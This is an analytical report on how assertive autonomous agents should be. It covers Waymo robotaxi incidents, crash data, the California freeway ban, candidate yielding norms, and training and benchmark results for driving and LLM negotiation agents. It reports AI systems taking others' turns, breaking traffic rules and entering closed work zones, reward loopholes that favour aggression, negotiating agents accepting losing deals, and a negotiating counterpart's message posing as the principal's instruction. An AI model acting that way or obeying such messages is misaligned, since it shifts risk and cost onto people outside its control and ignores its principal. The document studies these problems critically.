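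Suppose a driverless car arrives at a junction from a person's right and is turning left, while she is going straight. The car has priority by law because it is on the right, but she thinks she has priority because she is going straight, so both may go. If they swap places, the car yields because she is now on the right, and she yields because she is turning left, so both wait.

A car that applies traffic law perfectly can still crash or deadlock with a careful driver who is slightly wrong about the law. The car should treat its legal priority as a reason to expect the other driver to yield, then check that she is yielding.

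### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's robotaxis used to have a reputation for extreme politeness. In December 2025, Ludwick told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand on San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One frequent passenger had avoided taking them downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thought they manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed uncomfortably close to other cars.

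People outside the cars described several kinds of behaviour to Bindley:

- A pedestrian said that a Waymo started accelerating towards the crosswalk he was on as soon as he had passed the front of it.
- At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn.
- Police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn at a sign forbidding it.
- A resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop without fully stopping. Waymo says that its cars are designed to stop completely.

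Only the first two incidents involve a contested claim. The pedestrian no longer needed the space in front of the car, but he would have had little margin had he turned back. The car at the four-way stop may have taken another driver's turn, which would be aggressive. The U-turn was just illegal. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents, so it isn't clear which of them, if any, resulted from the effort to make the cars more assertive.

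Despite these complaints, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, according to the company. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% lower. At intersections, where taking someone else's turn is most dangerous, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404.

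Waymo's safety record did not get worse as its cars became more assertive. In an earlier update, at about 170 million miles, Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes. For the total to stay at 82%, the reduction over the next 100 million miles must have been between about 81% and 83%, assuming a similar human benchmark. The reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death rose from 91% at 100 million miles, in the figures Bindley quoted, to 95%. But Waymo changed its software gradually, so there is no clean comparison of passive and assertive cars.

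Waymo calculated these figures itself, using a benchmark that includes an estimate of unreported human crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Both analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Neither can show whether the cars go when it is someone else's turn, because crash statistics leave out cases where another driver brakes in time or a pedestrian jumps back.

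### The freeway ban

Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars had problems in November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California on 5 November. The next day, another met a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol cars held back traffic so crews could clear debris. Potter describes a video of the car edging towards an opening and hesitating before officers closed the gap (*A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*).

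California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV acted mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. Waymo said that an incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

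*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a recall document that describes the first fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo issued an earlier recall in June after its vehicles entered construction zones 13 times, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall*.

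None of these accounts links the closures to the effort to make the cars more assertive. The traffic break is more ambiguous, because an assertive car might also edge towards a gap in ordinary traffic. But Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes that incident to software that can't always interpret an unfamiliar situation.

The incidents still matter to how assertive a car should be, because a car has to recognise someone else's claim before it can respect it. A passive car that misunderstands a row of cones will probably stop and block a lane, whereas a confident one may drive on towards the workers. It makes sense for a company to increase assertiveness one kind of situation at a time, starting with those the car reliably understands.

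### Citing a car without a driver

When San Bruno officers pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, a company operator apologised through a speaker. The officers could not issue a ticket because California law did not then let police cite a car without a driver. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has to report it to the DMV.

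The DMV can also restrict the company's permit, which is a much stronger sanction than a ticket. Potter found no report of a citation for the traffic break, but five days later the DMV took every Waymo in California off the freeways. A permit restriction suits software better than a ticket does because it affects every car that shares the fault.

But suspending a permit is too blunt for minor offences. If a car takes someone's turn at a four-way stop, the other driver probably won't report it, and no regulator would ban a fleet over it. If a company's cars did this thousands of times a day, each victim would lose only a few seconds and the company would keep the benefit. Regulators would need the company's own driving records to notice.

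### Five possible norms

An agent could follow the legal right of way. The law is public and applies equally to everyone, and a court can decide afterwards who was wrong. It also protects people when a driver's own estimate of the risk isn't good enough. A driver who can't see any children near a stopped school bus should stop anyway, because a child may run out from behind it. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that a school district in Austin listed at least five more school-bus violations after Waymo said it had fixed its software.

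The law is a better guide to when an agent must yield than to when it should go. It doesn't resolve every conflict, such as the one over the double yellow line, and having priority doesn't make it safe to go when the other driver has misunderstood the rule.

Another option is to do what a competent human would. Hogan didn't know what a traffic break was the first time one happened, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because it was obvious that drivers shouldn't pass a police car swerving with its lights on. No programmer can write a rule for every such event, so an agent needs something like this common sense. The Cornell results also suggest that people find it easier to deal with a car that drives in a familiar way.

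It is hard to decide which humans are competent. Yang and colleagues asked participants who disliked the never-yielding car whether its behaviour was familiar. All but two said yes, because they expect such driving in New York. One participant rated its familiarity ten out of ten and also reported being very stressed. A car that learned from ordinary drivers would pick up their bad habits along with their common sense, so its designers need some other standard for choosing whom to copy.

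An agent could also press only where the other party loses little, as when a driver loses 5 seconds by yielding in the junction game. This norm would allow most of what Ludwick described. But the agent has to count unlikely losses as well as typical ones. If one driver in a hundred hasn't seen the agent and will crash into it, the average loss to the other driver is about 15 seconds, not 5.

Small losses also add up when a fleet repeats them. Someone who gives way to its cars ten times a day, for 5 seconds each time, loses about five hours a year. In bargaining, where each extra dollar for one side comes from the other, the norm might mean not pressing a counterpart who has no good alternative to a deal.

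A stricter norm is never to move risk onto someone more vulnerable. A pedestrian, cyclist or road worker can die in a collision that barely dents a car, so a car shouldn't put them in more danger to save its passenger time. Taken literally, the norm would stop cars from driving near people. A workable version would forbid any action that puts the more vulnerable person at noticeably more risk than waiting would. That would rule out creeping toward someone on a crosswalk or squeezing past an oncoming cyclist to get around a truck.

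Waiting isn't always safer for others, though. A car that stops to let a pedestrian cross a road with several lanes may encourage her to walk into the next lane, where drivers can't see her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions an empty Waymo in Denver that stopped suddenly in the street, after which three human-driven vehicles crashed. Police didn't blame the Waymo and cited one of the drivers for following too closely.

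Maxwell's main story shows how hard it is to say what counts as risk. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crosswalk in San Francisco just as a Waymo moved off from a stop sign. Her father rushed between her and the car with a stroller, and the car stopped about 4 metres away. He believes she could easily have died, while Waymo says the car had detected them and already stopped.

If the car was moving at 10 kilometres an hour, it would have needed about 2 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and grip as in the earlier stopping-distance example. The child may have been safe throughout, but her father had no way to know that, so he put himself in front of the car. Even a car that can stop in time should wait for a small child to reach the kerb. No source connects this incident to Waymo's effort to make its cars more assertive.

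Finally, an agent could give way to anyone with authority to direct it. The traffic break and the hand-signal recall involve this norm most clearly. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't really a police officer, or if the car loses sight of whoever is directing traffic.

Whether a self-driving car should obey a person's signal can depend on what the signal tells it to do. Obeying a false signal to stop usually loses a little time, but obeying a false signal to go could send the car into cross traffic. The car should therefore stop for almost anyone who plausibly tells it to, but it should go through a red light only if it can identify the person signaling and see that the way is clear. Pranksters could use this rule to trap a car and its passengers, so a remote operator needs to be able to step in. A negotiating agent has the same problem when a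 counterpart sends a message that looks like an instruction from the agent's own principal.

These norms conflict less if each has a separate job. Authority and vulnerability can set limits that hold however much time the agent would save by breaking them. Within those limits, the law determines who should normally yield, and human custom helps the agent predict whether they will. The agent can then press its remaining claims if the other party would lose little. For example, a car stuck behind a delivery truck could cross the line if it had a clear view, nobody was coming and no officer was holding it back. Negotiators also need a separate rule against deception, because inventing a rival offer can be wrong even if the counterpart loses very little.

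### Whether machines should have the same latitude as people

People often let one another bend rules and press claims. One argument for giving a driverless car the same latitude is that its passengers have as much right to use the road as anyone in an ordinary car. If the car must wait behind every delivery truck, its passengers lose time, and so does everyone behind them. It also seems odd to hold the safer driver to a stricter standard. If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they are arguably better at judging when it is safe to go.

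One objection is that some of this latitude is tolerated rather than permitted. Police ignore many rolling stops because they can't watch every junction and because people are imperfect. Those reasons don't excuse a company that programs its cars to make rolling stops, because it chooses in advance to break the rule everywhere. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops when it is safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk.

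Cars that share software also tend to share mistakes. When one human driver misreads a construction closure, the next may well get it right, but three Waymos entered the same closure on Route 101. A fleet can have an excellent overall crash rate even if every car has the same dangerous flaw, so a good average record doesn't justify latitude in situations it barely covers.

People also manage close encounters with eye contact and gestures. A participant in the Cornell study recalled meeting Waymos at hilly intersections in San Francisco, where both would stop and wait for each other for up to 30 seconds. Gestures didn't help, and the participant usually went first. A car that can't resolve misunderstandings through eye contact or gestures needs to leave more room for them.

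On balance, the case for giving a driverless car the same latitude as a human driver is good when the car has shown that it understands the situation and can still stop if it is wrong, such as when it takes its turn at a junction or passes a parked truck with a clear view. The case is much weaker when the car would be relying on other people's tolerance, or when a mistake would endanger a pedestrian.

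There is a similar argument for letting negotiating agents bluff about their limits. If human negotiators may do it and an agent may not, the agent's principal is at a disadvantage. But custom excuses such bluffs only if both sides know the custom, and a person may assume that a machine reports its principal's limit accurately. An agent can avoid the problem by saying at the start that it won't disclose or confirm any limit. It can then refuse an offer as firmly as needed without lying about why.

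## Training and testing assertiveness

To teach an agent a norm such as "press a claim only if the other party would lose little", developers have to turn it into something the agent can learn from, usually examples to copy or a reward to maximise. They then need a test that can show whether the agent learned it.

### Copying people

Developers can record people driving or bargaining and train a network to predict what they did next, a method called behavioural cloning. Nobody has to define the right level of assertiveness, because the agent learns the average level in the recordings. It also learns bad habits, including the never-yielding driving that people in the Cornell study disliked but found familiar. Developers could remove the worst drives, but they would then have to decide which drives are bad, a judgement that copying was meant to avoid.

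A copied policy also tends to fail in situations the recordings don't cover. A small error puts the car where no recorded driver has been, which makes its next prediction worse, and the errors build up. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, trained a cloned policy on 34 encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds. In one simulated run, the cloned driver passed the crossing and then stopped for no reason. In another, it stopped for a pedestrian who had already crossed. More recordings would probably fix these mistakes, but not the bad habits the policy copies from human drivers.

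### Social value orientation

Developers can instead write other people's interests into the reward. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person values others' welfare relative to their own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) expresses it as an angle, φ:

U_total = cos(φ) × U_self + sin(φ) × U_other

At 0° the agent counts only its own interests, at 90° only the other party's, and at 45° both equally. That paper used angles between 0° and 90° so that a car would yield to a pedestrian when necessary. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied the same idea to motorway merging to improve the result for the whole group of vehicles.

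Adjusting a single number is convenient, but it doesn't always change behaviour smoothly. In the junction game, yielding delays either driver by 5 seconds, so the agent prefers to go first at any angle below 45° and to yield at any angle above it. An agent selling something and haggling only over the price also switches at 45°, from wanting the highest price it can get to wanting the lowest, because each extra dollar it receives is a dollar less for the buyer. No angle makes it prefer a price in between, unless the formula gives less weight to each further dollar that a party gains.

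Altruism doesn't settle who goes first, either. If two purely altruistic drivers (each with an angle of 90°) meet at the junction, each wants the other to go. Let q be the chance that the other driver goes. Going is then a loss of 1,000q + 5(1 − q), and waiting is a loss of 8(1 − q). The two losses are equal when q is 3/1003, or about 0.3%, compared with 0.8% for two selfish drivers. The altruists therefore both wait even more often, in 99.4% of meetings.

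The formula also doesn't account for who is entitled to what. It gives a pedestrian halfway over a crossing the same weight as one who has just reached the kerb.

### Courteous planning

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that as planners got better at predicting how drivers would respond, cars went from being too timid to cutting people off. They kept the leader-follower planner but charged the car for the extra cost that it imposes on the human driver:

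C_robot = C_self + λ × max{0, C_human − C_alt}

C_human is the driver's cost under the robot's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost she could have had in some stated alternative. The weight λ sets how much courtesy matters. Using C_human alone would also penalize the car for delays it did not cause, which could make it too cautious. The car gets no reward for making her better off than in the alternative.

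Sun and colleagues considered three alternatives:

- The robot car isn't there.
- The robot car does everything it can to help her.
- The robot car carries on as it was.

The choice of alternative matters when she wants to turn right and the robot is approaching from her left, going straight. Under the first two alternatives, she could turn at once, so the robot brakes to avoid a large penalty for delaying her. Under the third, she would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot goes first because it incurs no penalty.

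The third alternative has a loophole. The car recalculates it at every step from its own current movement, so once the car is speeding toward a junction, continuing to do so counts as harmless. A designer could close the loophole by using the legal right of way as the alternative, though Sun and colleagues did not test this. In the junction game, going first saves the agent 5 seconds and delays the other driver by 5. If the agent has priority, she would have lost those 5 seconds anyway, so the penalty is zero and the agent goes. If she has priority, the penalty is 5λ, and the agent yields whenever λ is above 1. Using the right of way comes much closer to assertiveness than any value of φ does, provided that the agent knows the rule and still checks that the other driver is yielding.

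In simulation, cars with a higher λ left bigger gaps when they merged, and waited for oncoming drivers before turning left. In another scenario, the robot's lane was blocked and a human driver was approaching in the opposite lane. With a very high λ, the robot reversed to stop the car behind it from pulling out in front of her. It was not set to be courteous to the driver behind, so it acted aggressively towards that driver to help the oncoming one. Sun and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be impractical on real roads, and that it is hard to be courteous to many people at once.

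They also tested whether people drive courteously. Using 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway, they estimated drivers' cost functions with and without the courtesy term, then planned another 53 lane changes with each version. The lane changes planned with courtesy were much closer to the drivers' own and left more room for the car behind. This suggests that λ could be learned from people, but Sun and colleagues warn that a good model of human drivers may be the wrong objective for a car. They suggest a higher λ than people's, especially for cars with no passengers.

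*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines the two methods. It multiplies the car's own cost by cos(φ) and the courtesy term by sin(φ), and keeps φ at or below 45°, so courtesy never gets more weight than the car's own cost.

### Self-play and varied partners

In self-play, an agent learns by trial and error against copies of itself. Developers don't need recordings and can run as many encounters as their computers allow. But any convention works if both copies follow it. At a junction, two copies that let the car on the left go first do as well as two that let the car on the right go first. In a city where drivers give way to the right, copies that learned to give way to the left would go when people expected them to wait.

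A similar problem arose when Wang, Dogar and Markkula trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together, each with its own network. In the versions without realistic limits on how the two could move, the pedestrian always crossed first and the driver never slowed to yield. At the real crossing, drivers sometimes went first and sometimes slowed to let pedestrians cross.

Training against varied partners makes it harder for an agent to rely on a private convention, but the mix of partners also determines how assertive the agent becomes. In the junction game, going is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.8% of drivers are stubborn, meaning they go regardless of what the agent does. An agent that can't tell drivers apart will learn to wait for everyone if 2% of its training partners are stubborn, and to go if only 0.5% are. If the true figure is 1%, the second agent will lose an average of 10 seconds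 per meeting by going, compared with 8 if it waited. Developers rarely know the share of stubborn drivers that precisely, so they also need to teach the agent to watch what each driver does.

### Teaching language models to bargain

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports experiments on the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. The models haggled over items from Craigslist and Amazon for up to ten rounds, and each side knew only its own price limit. They first learned to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. They then negotiated with GPT-4.1 and learned from a reward through reinforcement learning. The researchers kept this opponent fixed partly because two agents that learn together can settle into a degenerate pattern.

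The table shows some results against GPT-4.1 when a worthwhile price existed. The last two columns show the deal rate multiplied by each side's share of the gains, with every item counted equally.

| Model and role | Deals closed | Model's share of each deal | Model's overall gain | GPT-4.1's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, untrained | 53.5% | 22.4% | 12% | 42% |
| 8B buyer, after imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 28% | 41% |
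| 14B seller, untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% | 59% |
| 14B seller, after imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | 25–34% | 16–24% |
| 14B seller, after both stages | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% | 59% |

The range of 51–68% covers sellers of both sizes at different price levels and against both test opponents.

Imitation training more than doubled the small buyer's overall gain and left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged. The extra money came from deals that would previously have failed, so the training created value. The larger seller learned to hold out for a bigger share and lost half its deals, and both it and the buyers ended up with less than before training. Reinforcement learning then brought the seller back to roughly where it had started.

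The reward explains much of this reversal. It gave a model up to 1 point for its share of the gains and up to 1.5 for well-formed, consistent moves. A losing deal and no deal both earned zero for the share, so the reward did not discourage the model from accepting a loss. When no worthwhile price existed, the untrained 8B seller accepted a losing deal 4% of the time against GPT-4.1. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%. Against o3-mini, which the model had not faced in training, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%. The researchers suggest an explicit penalty for losing deals and a wider range of training opponents.

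### Feedback based on what people prefer

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, based their feedback on human judgements. They showed 180 people pairs of negotiations, asked which one was better, and fitted a score for buyers to the answers:

Score = 1.01 × (W − P)/(W − C) + 0.88 × (A − P)/(A − C) + 1.10 × S

W is the most the buyer would pay, P the final price, C the seller's cost and A the seller's opening price. S measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

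Oh and colleagues then had models use the score as feedback during a negotiation. The two baselines were prompting the model to reason before each move and following a fixed schedule that raised the offer from 50% to 100% of the budget. The table gives averages for six buyer models against a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller.

| Method | Score and deals, one product | Score and deals, several products |
|---|---|---|
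| Reasoning before each move | 1.58, 96.4% | 1.54, 92.0% |
| Fixed schedule | 1.00, 36.2% | 1.11, 57.0% |
| Score as feedback | 1.75, 96.6% | 1.79, 96.1% |

With one product, the feedback barely changed the deal rate, so most of the improvement over the reasoning baseline must have come from lower prices, at the seller's expense. With several products, some of the improvement came from closing more deals.

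They also trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on negotiations that people had preferred. In negotiations over several products, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65.3% to 93.1%. If failed negotiations score zero, its average score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57, so most of the gain came from making more deals, which benefits the seller too. Its score in negotiations over one product hardly changed.

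The score can't separate these two kinds of gain. If a buyer would pay $500, the seller's cost is $400 and the opening price is $550, lowering the final price from $450 to $440 raises the score by 0.16, because the formula counts the buyer's $10 twice and leaves out the seller's loss. An agent that maximised this score would leave the seller some profit only when the deal required it. The models also had the grading formula, which makes their scores less impressive, although Oh and colleagues found that deal rates, prices and profits supported the same conclusion.

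### Why replaying traffic is a poor test

A common way to test driving software is to put it into a recording of real traffic. The software controls one car, and everyone else does what they did in the recording. This is a reasonable way to check whether a car can stay in its lane, but the recorded people can't respond to the car by yielding or resisting.

For example, a recorded driver may have kept her speed because nobody was trying to merge. If the software starts a merge that she would have allowed, her recorded car will still hit the software's car, and the test will count a sound decision as a failure. Another recorded driver may have braked to let someone in. If the software cuts in at that moment much more sharply than the original driver did, the gap will still open, so the test will miss the danger that a real driver might have closed it. Replay also unfairly penalizes a timid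 car, because the recorded car behind will hit it if it stops where the original driver kept going.

In a reactive simulation, the simulated parties respond to the agent. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a simulator built from real drives that offers both reactive and non-reactive tests. Its reactive cars follow the middle of the lane and set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on the distance to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists, the people an overassertive car is most likely to hurt, still replay their recorded movements and don't respond to the agent, because the designers considered their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

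*Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that simple reactive cars can react unnaturally. They can brake for a car that cuts in but can't swerve or change lanes, and they will probably give way to anything that gets in front of them. An aggressive planner could therefore do well against them.

In results from *CaRL* (2025), the original human drives scored 93.5 in replayed traffic but only 80.3 in reactive traffic. The people had not become worse drivers. Their recorded paths could no longer adapt once the simulated cars departed from what really happened. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with simulated drivers that learned from data, which changed the scores again. These are the results for a set of difficult scenarios:

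| Planner | Formula-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, which follows written rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, which learned from data | 60.3 | 73.4 |

PDM-Closed scored 15 points higher than PlanTF in one kind of traffic and 6 points lower in the other. The human drives' higher score suggests that the learned traffic is more realistic, though this traffic may also favour planners trained on similar recordings.

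### How realistic are simulated people?

Wang, Dogar and Markkula tried to make simulated people more realistic by giving them human limitations. They had recordings of 311 pedestrians and more than 49,000 vehicles at the Leeds crossing, but kept only the 34 encounters that involved just one pedestrian and one vehicle.

The simulated pedestrian judges the car's position less accurately when it is distant or away from where she is looking. She can change speed only between steps, and sudden changes take effort. The driver's view is also noisy, and the car takes time to reach the acceleration he chooses. These limits vary from person to person. Both learn by trial and error to get across quickly without a collision, and the driver receives a penalty for failing to yield.

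With all these limits, the simulated positions were on average 2.9 metres from the real ones, compared with 5.2 metres without any limits and 5.9 metres for the behavioural clone. The models ranked in the same order when Wang and colleagues fitted them to two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The full model also reproduced all three kinds of encounter in the recordings: the vehicle going first, the pedestrian going first while the vehicle slowed, and the pedestrian going first without the vehicle slowing. A version that limited movement but not vision also produced all three, but when yielding, its drivers reacted more abruptly and further from the pedestrian than real drivers did.

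This is a clear improvement, but the model was weakest at reproducing who went first, which matters most for assertiveness. In encounters where the real vehicle had gone first, the simulated pedestrian usually went first instead. When the simulated vehicle did go first, it drove more aggressively than the real one. A car trained with these simulated pedestrians might learn to expect people to push ahead when real people would wait.

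The rewards may also make the simulated people too bold. Each party earned 40 points for getting across, minus half a point per second, and lost 40 points for a collision, which also ended the run. A collision was therefore about as bad as 160 seconds of delay, whereas people in virtual reality had behaved as though avoiding one was worth almost any delay. Wang and colleagues set the time penalty by hand because estimating it from the data made training slow and unstable.

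The recorded pedestrians were also dealing with human drivers. People who have learned that a driverless car always stops may behave quite differently, so simulated pedestrians need to change their habits from one encounter to the next.

### Telling timid, assertive and aggressive agents apart

No single measure separates the three, but together these do:

- **Deadlock rate:** how often both parties wait for each other.
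- **Delay:** the time lost by the agent and by everyone else.
- **Going first:** how often the agent does so when entitled to, and how often when not.
- **Near misses:** how often the two parties pass through the same spot within, say, a second of each other.
- **Cost imposed:** how much more the other party lost than if both had followed the right of way.
- **Change over repeated meetings:** how these figures move as people get used to the agent.

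The figures below are invented to illustrate how the measures work together. Each agent has priority in half its meetings. As in the junction game, an agent is delayed 0 seconds if it goes first, 5 seconds if it yields and 8 seconds if both agents wait.

| | Timid | Assertive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlocks | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Agent's average delay | 5.0 s | 2.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Both parties' combined delay | 6.7 s | 5.2 s | 5.1 s |
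| Goes first when entitled | 20% | 96% | 99% |
| Goes first when not entitled | 0% | 2% | 90% |
| Near misses per 1,000 meetings | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Average cost imposed | 0.8 s | 0.2 s | 2.3 s |
| Goes first when entitled, after 20 meetings | 5% | 95% | 85% |

The aggressive agent has the fewest deadlocks and the least delay, even when the other party's delay counts as much as its own. It does this by taking other people's turns, as the rows for going first when not entitled and for cost imposed show. The timid agent has the fewest near misses, but it rarely takes its own turn, and people soon learn to push in ahead of it.

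Combining delay and near misses into one score doesn't solve the problem, because which agent scores best depends on how many seconds of delay a near miss counts as. The aggressive agent scores best if a near miss counts as less than about 5 seconds of combined delay, and the timid one does if it counts as more than about 1,400 seconds. A developer who trained an agent on either score would get an aggressive or timid agent accordingly. It is safer to set limits on near misses and on going first without priority, and then compare delays among the agents that meet those limits.

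### Testing negotiators beyond the deal rate

Deal rates can mislead in the same way. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which models negotiate a price with a simulated counterpart. A program chooses the counterpart's moves based on a limit, urgency and bargaining style that the evaluators know, and a language model only puts those moves into words. The evaluators can therefore tell what the agent should have worked out and how well it could have done.

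Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, some of which had no worthwhile price. Zhang and colleagues used six main measures: deals closed when a worthwhile price existed, the agent's share of the gains in those deals, its overall gain (the first multiplied by the second), deals made when no worthwhile price existed, errors in its beliefs about the counterpart, and serious rule violations, such as breaking its own price limit. A selection of the results shows how little the deal rate reveals:

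| Agent | Deals closed | Share of each deal | Overall gain | Belief error | Serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
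| Fixed 30% concessions | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | – | 0% |

Doubao closed the most deals of any model but gained much less than Claude. Grok had the most accurate beliefs but was only average at turning them into money. A simple program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer gained twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents more information to find out why they fell short. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's possible types closed only 1% of the gap between its result and the best achievable one. Telling GPT-4o-mini the counterpart's actual type still left 98% of its gap, so it needs training in what to offer more than in working out the counterpart's type. Every model also gained less when the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its bargaining style. Zhang and colleagues attribute this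 to the agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages.

These measures detect timid negotiators better than aggressive ones. Claude and Doubao closed almost every deal, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came out of the counterpart's share. None of the six main measures records whether an agent lied or pushed the other side into a bad deal. In the bilateral-trade tests, o3 was the most successful buyer, but GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of the negotiations where no worthwhile price existed. A test of assertiveness should penalize the agent for such deals and for any false statements that led to them.
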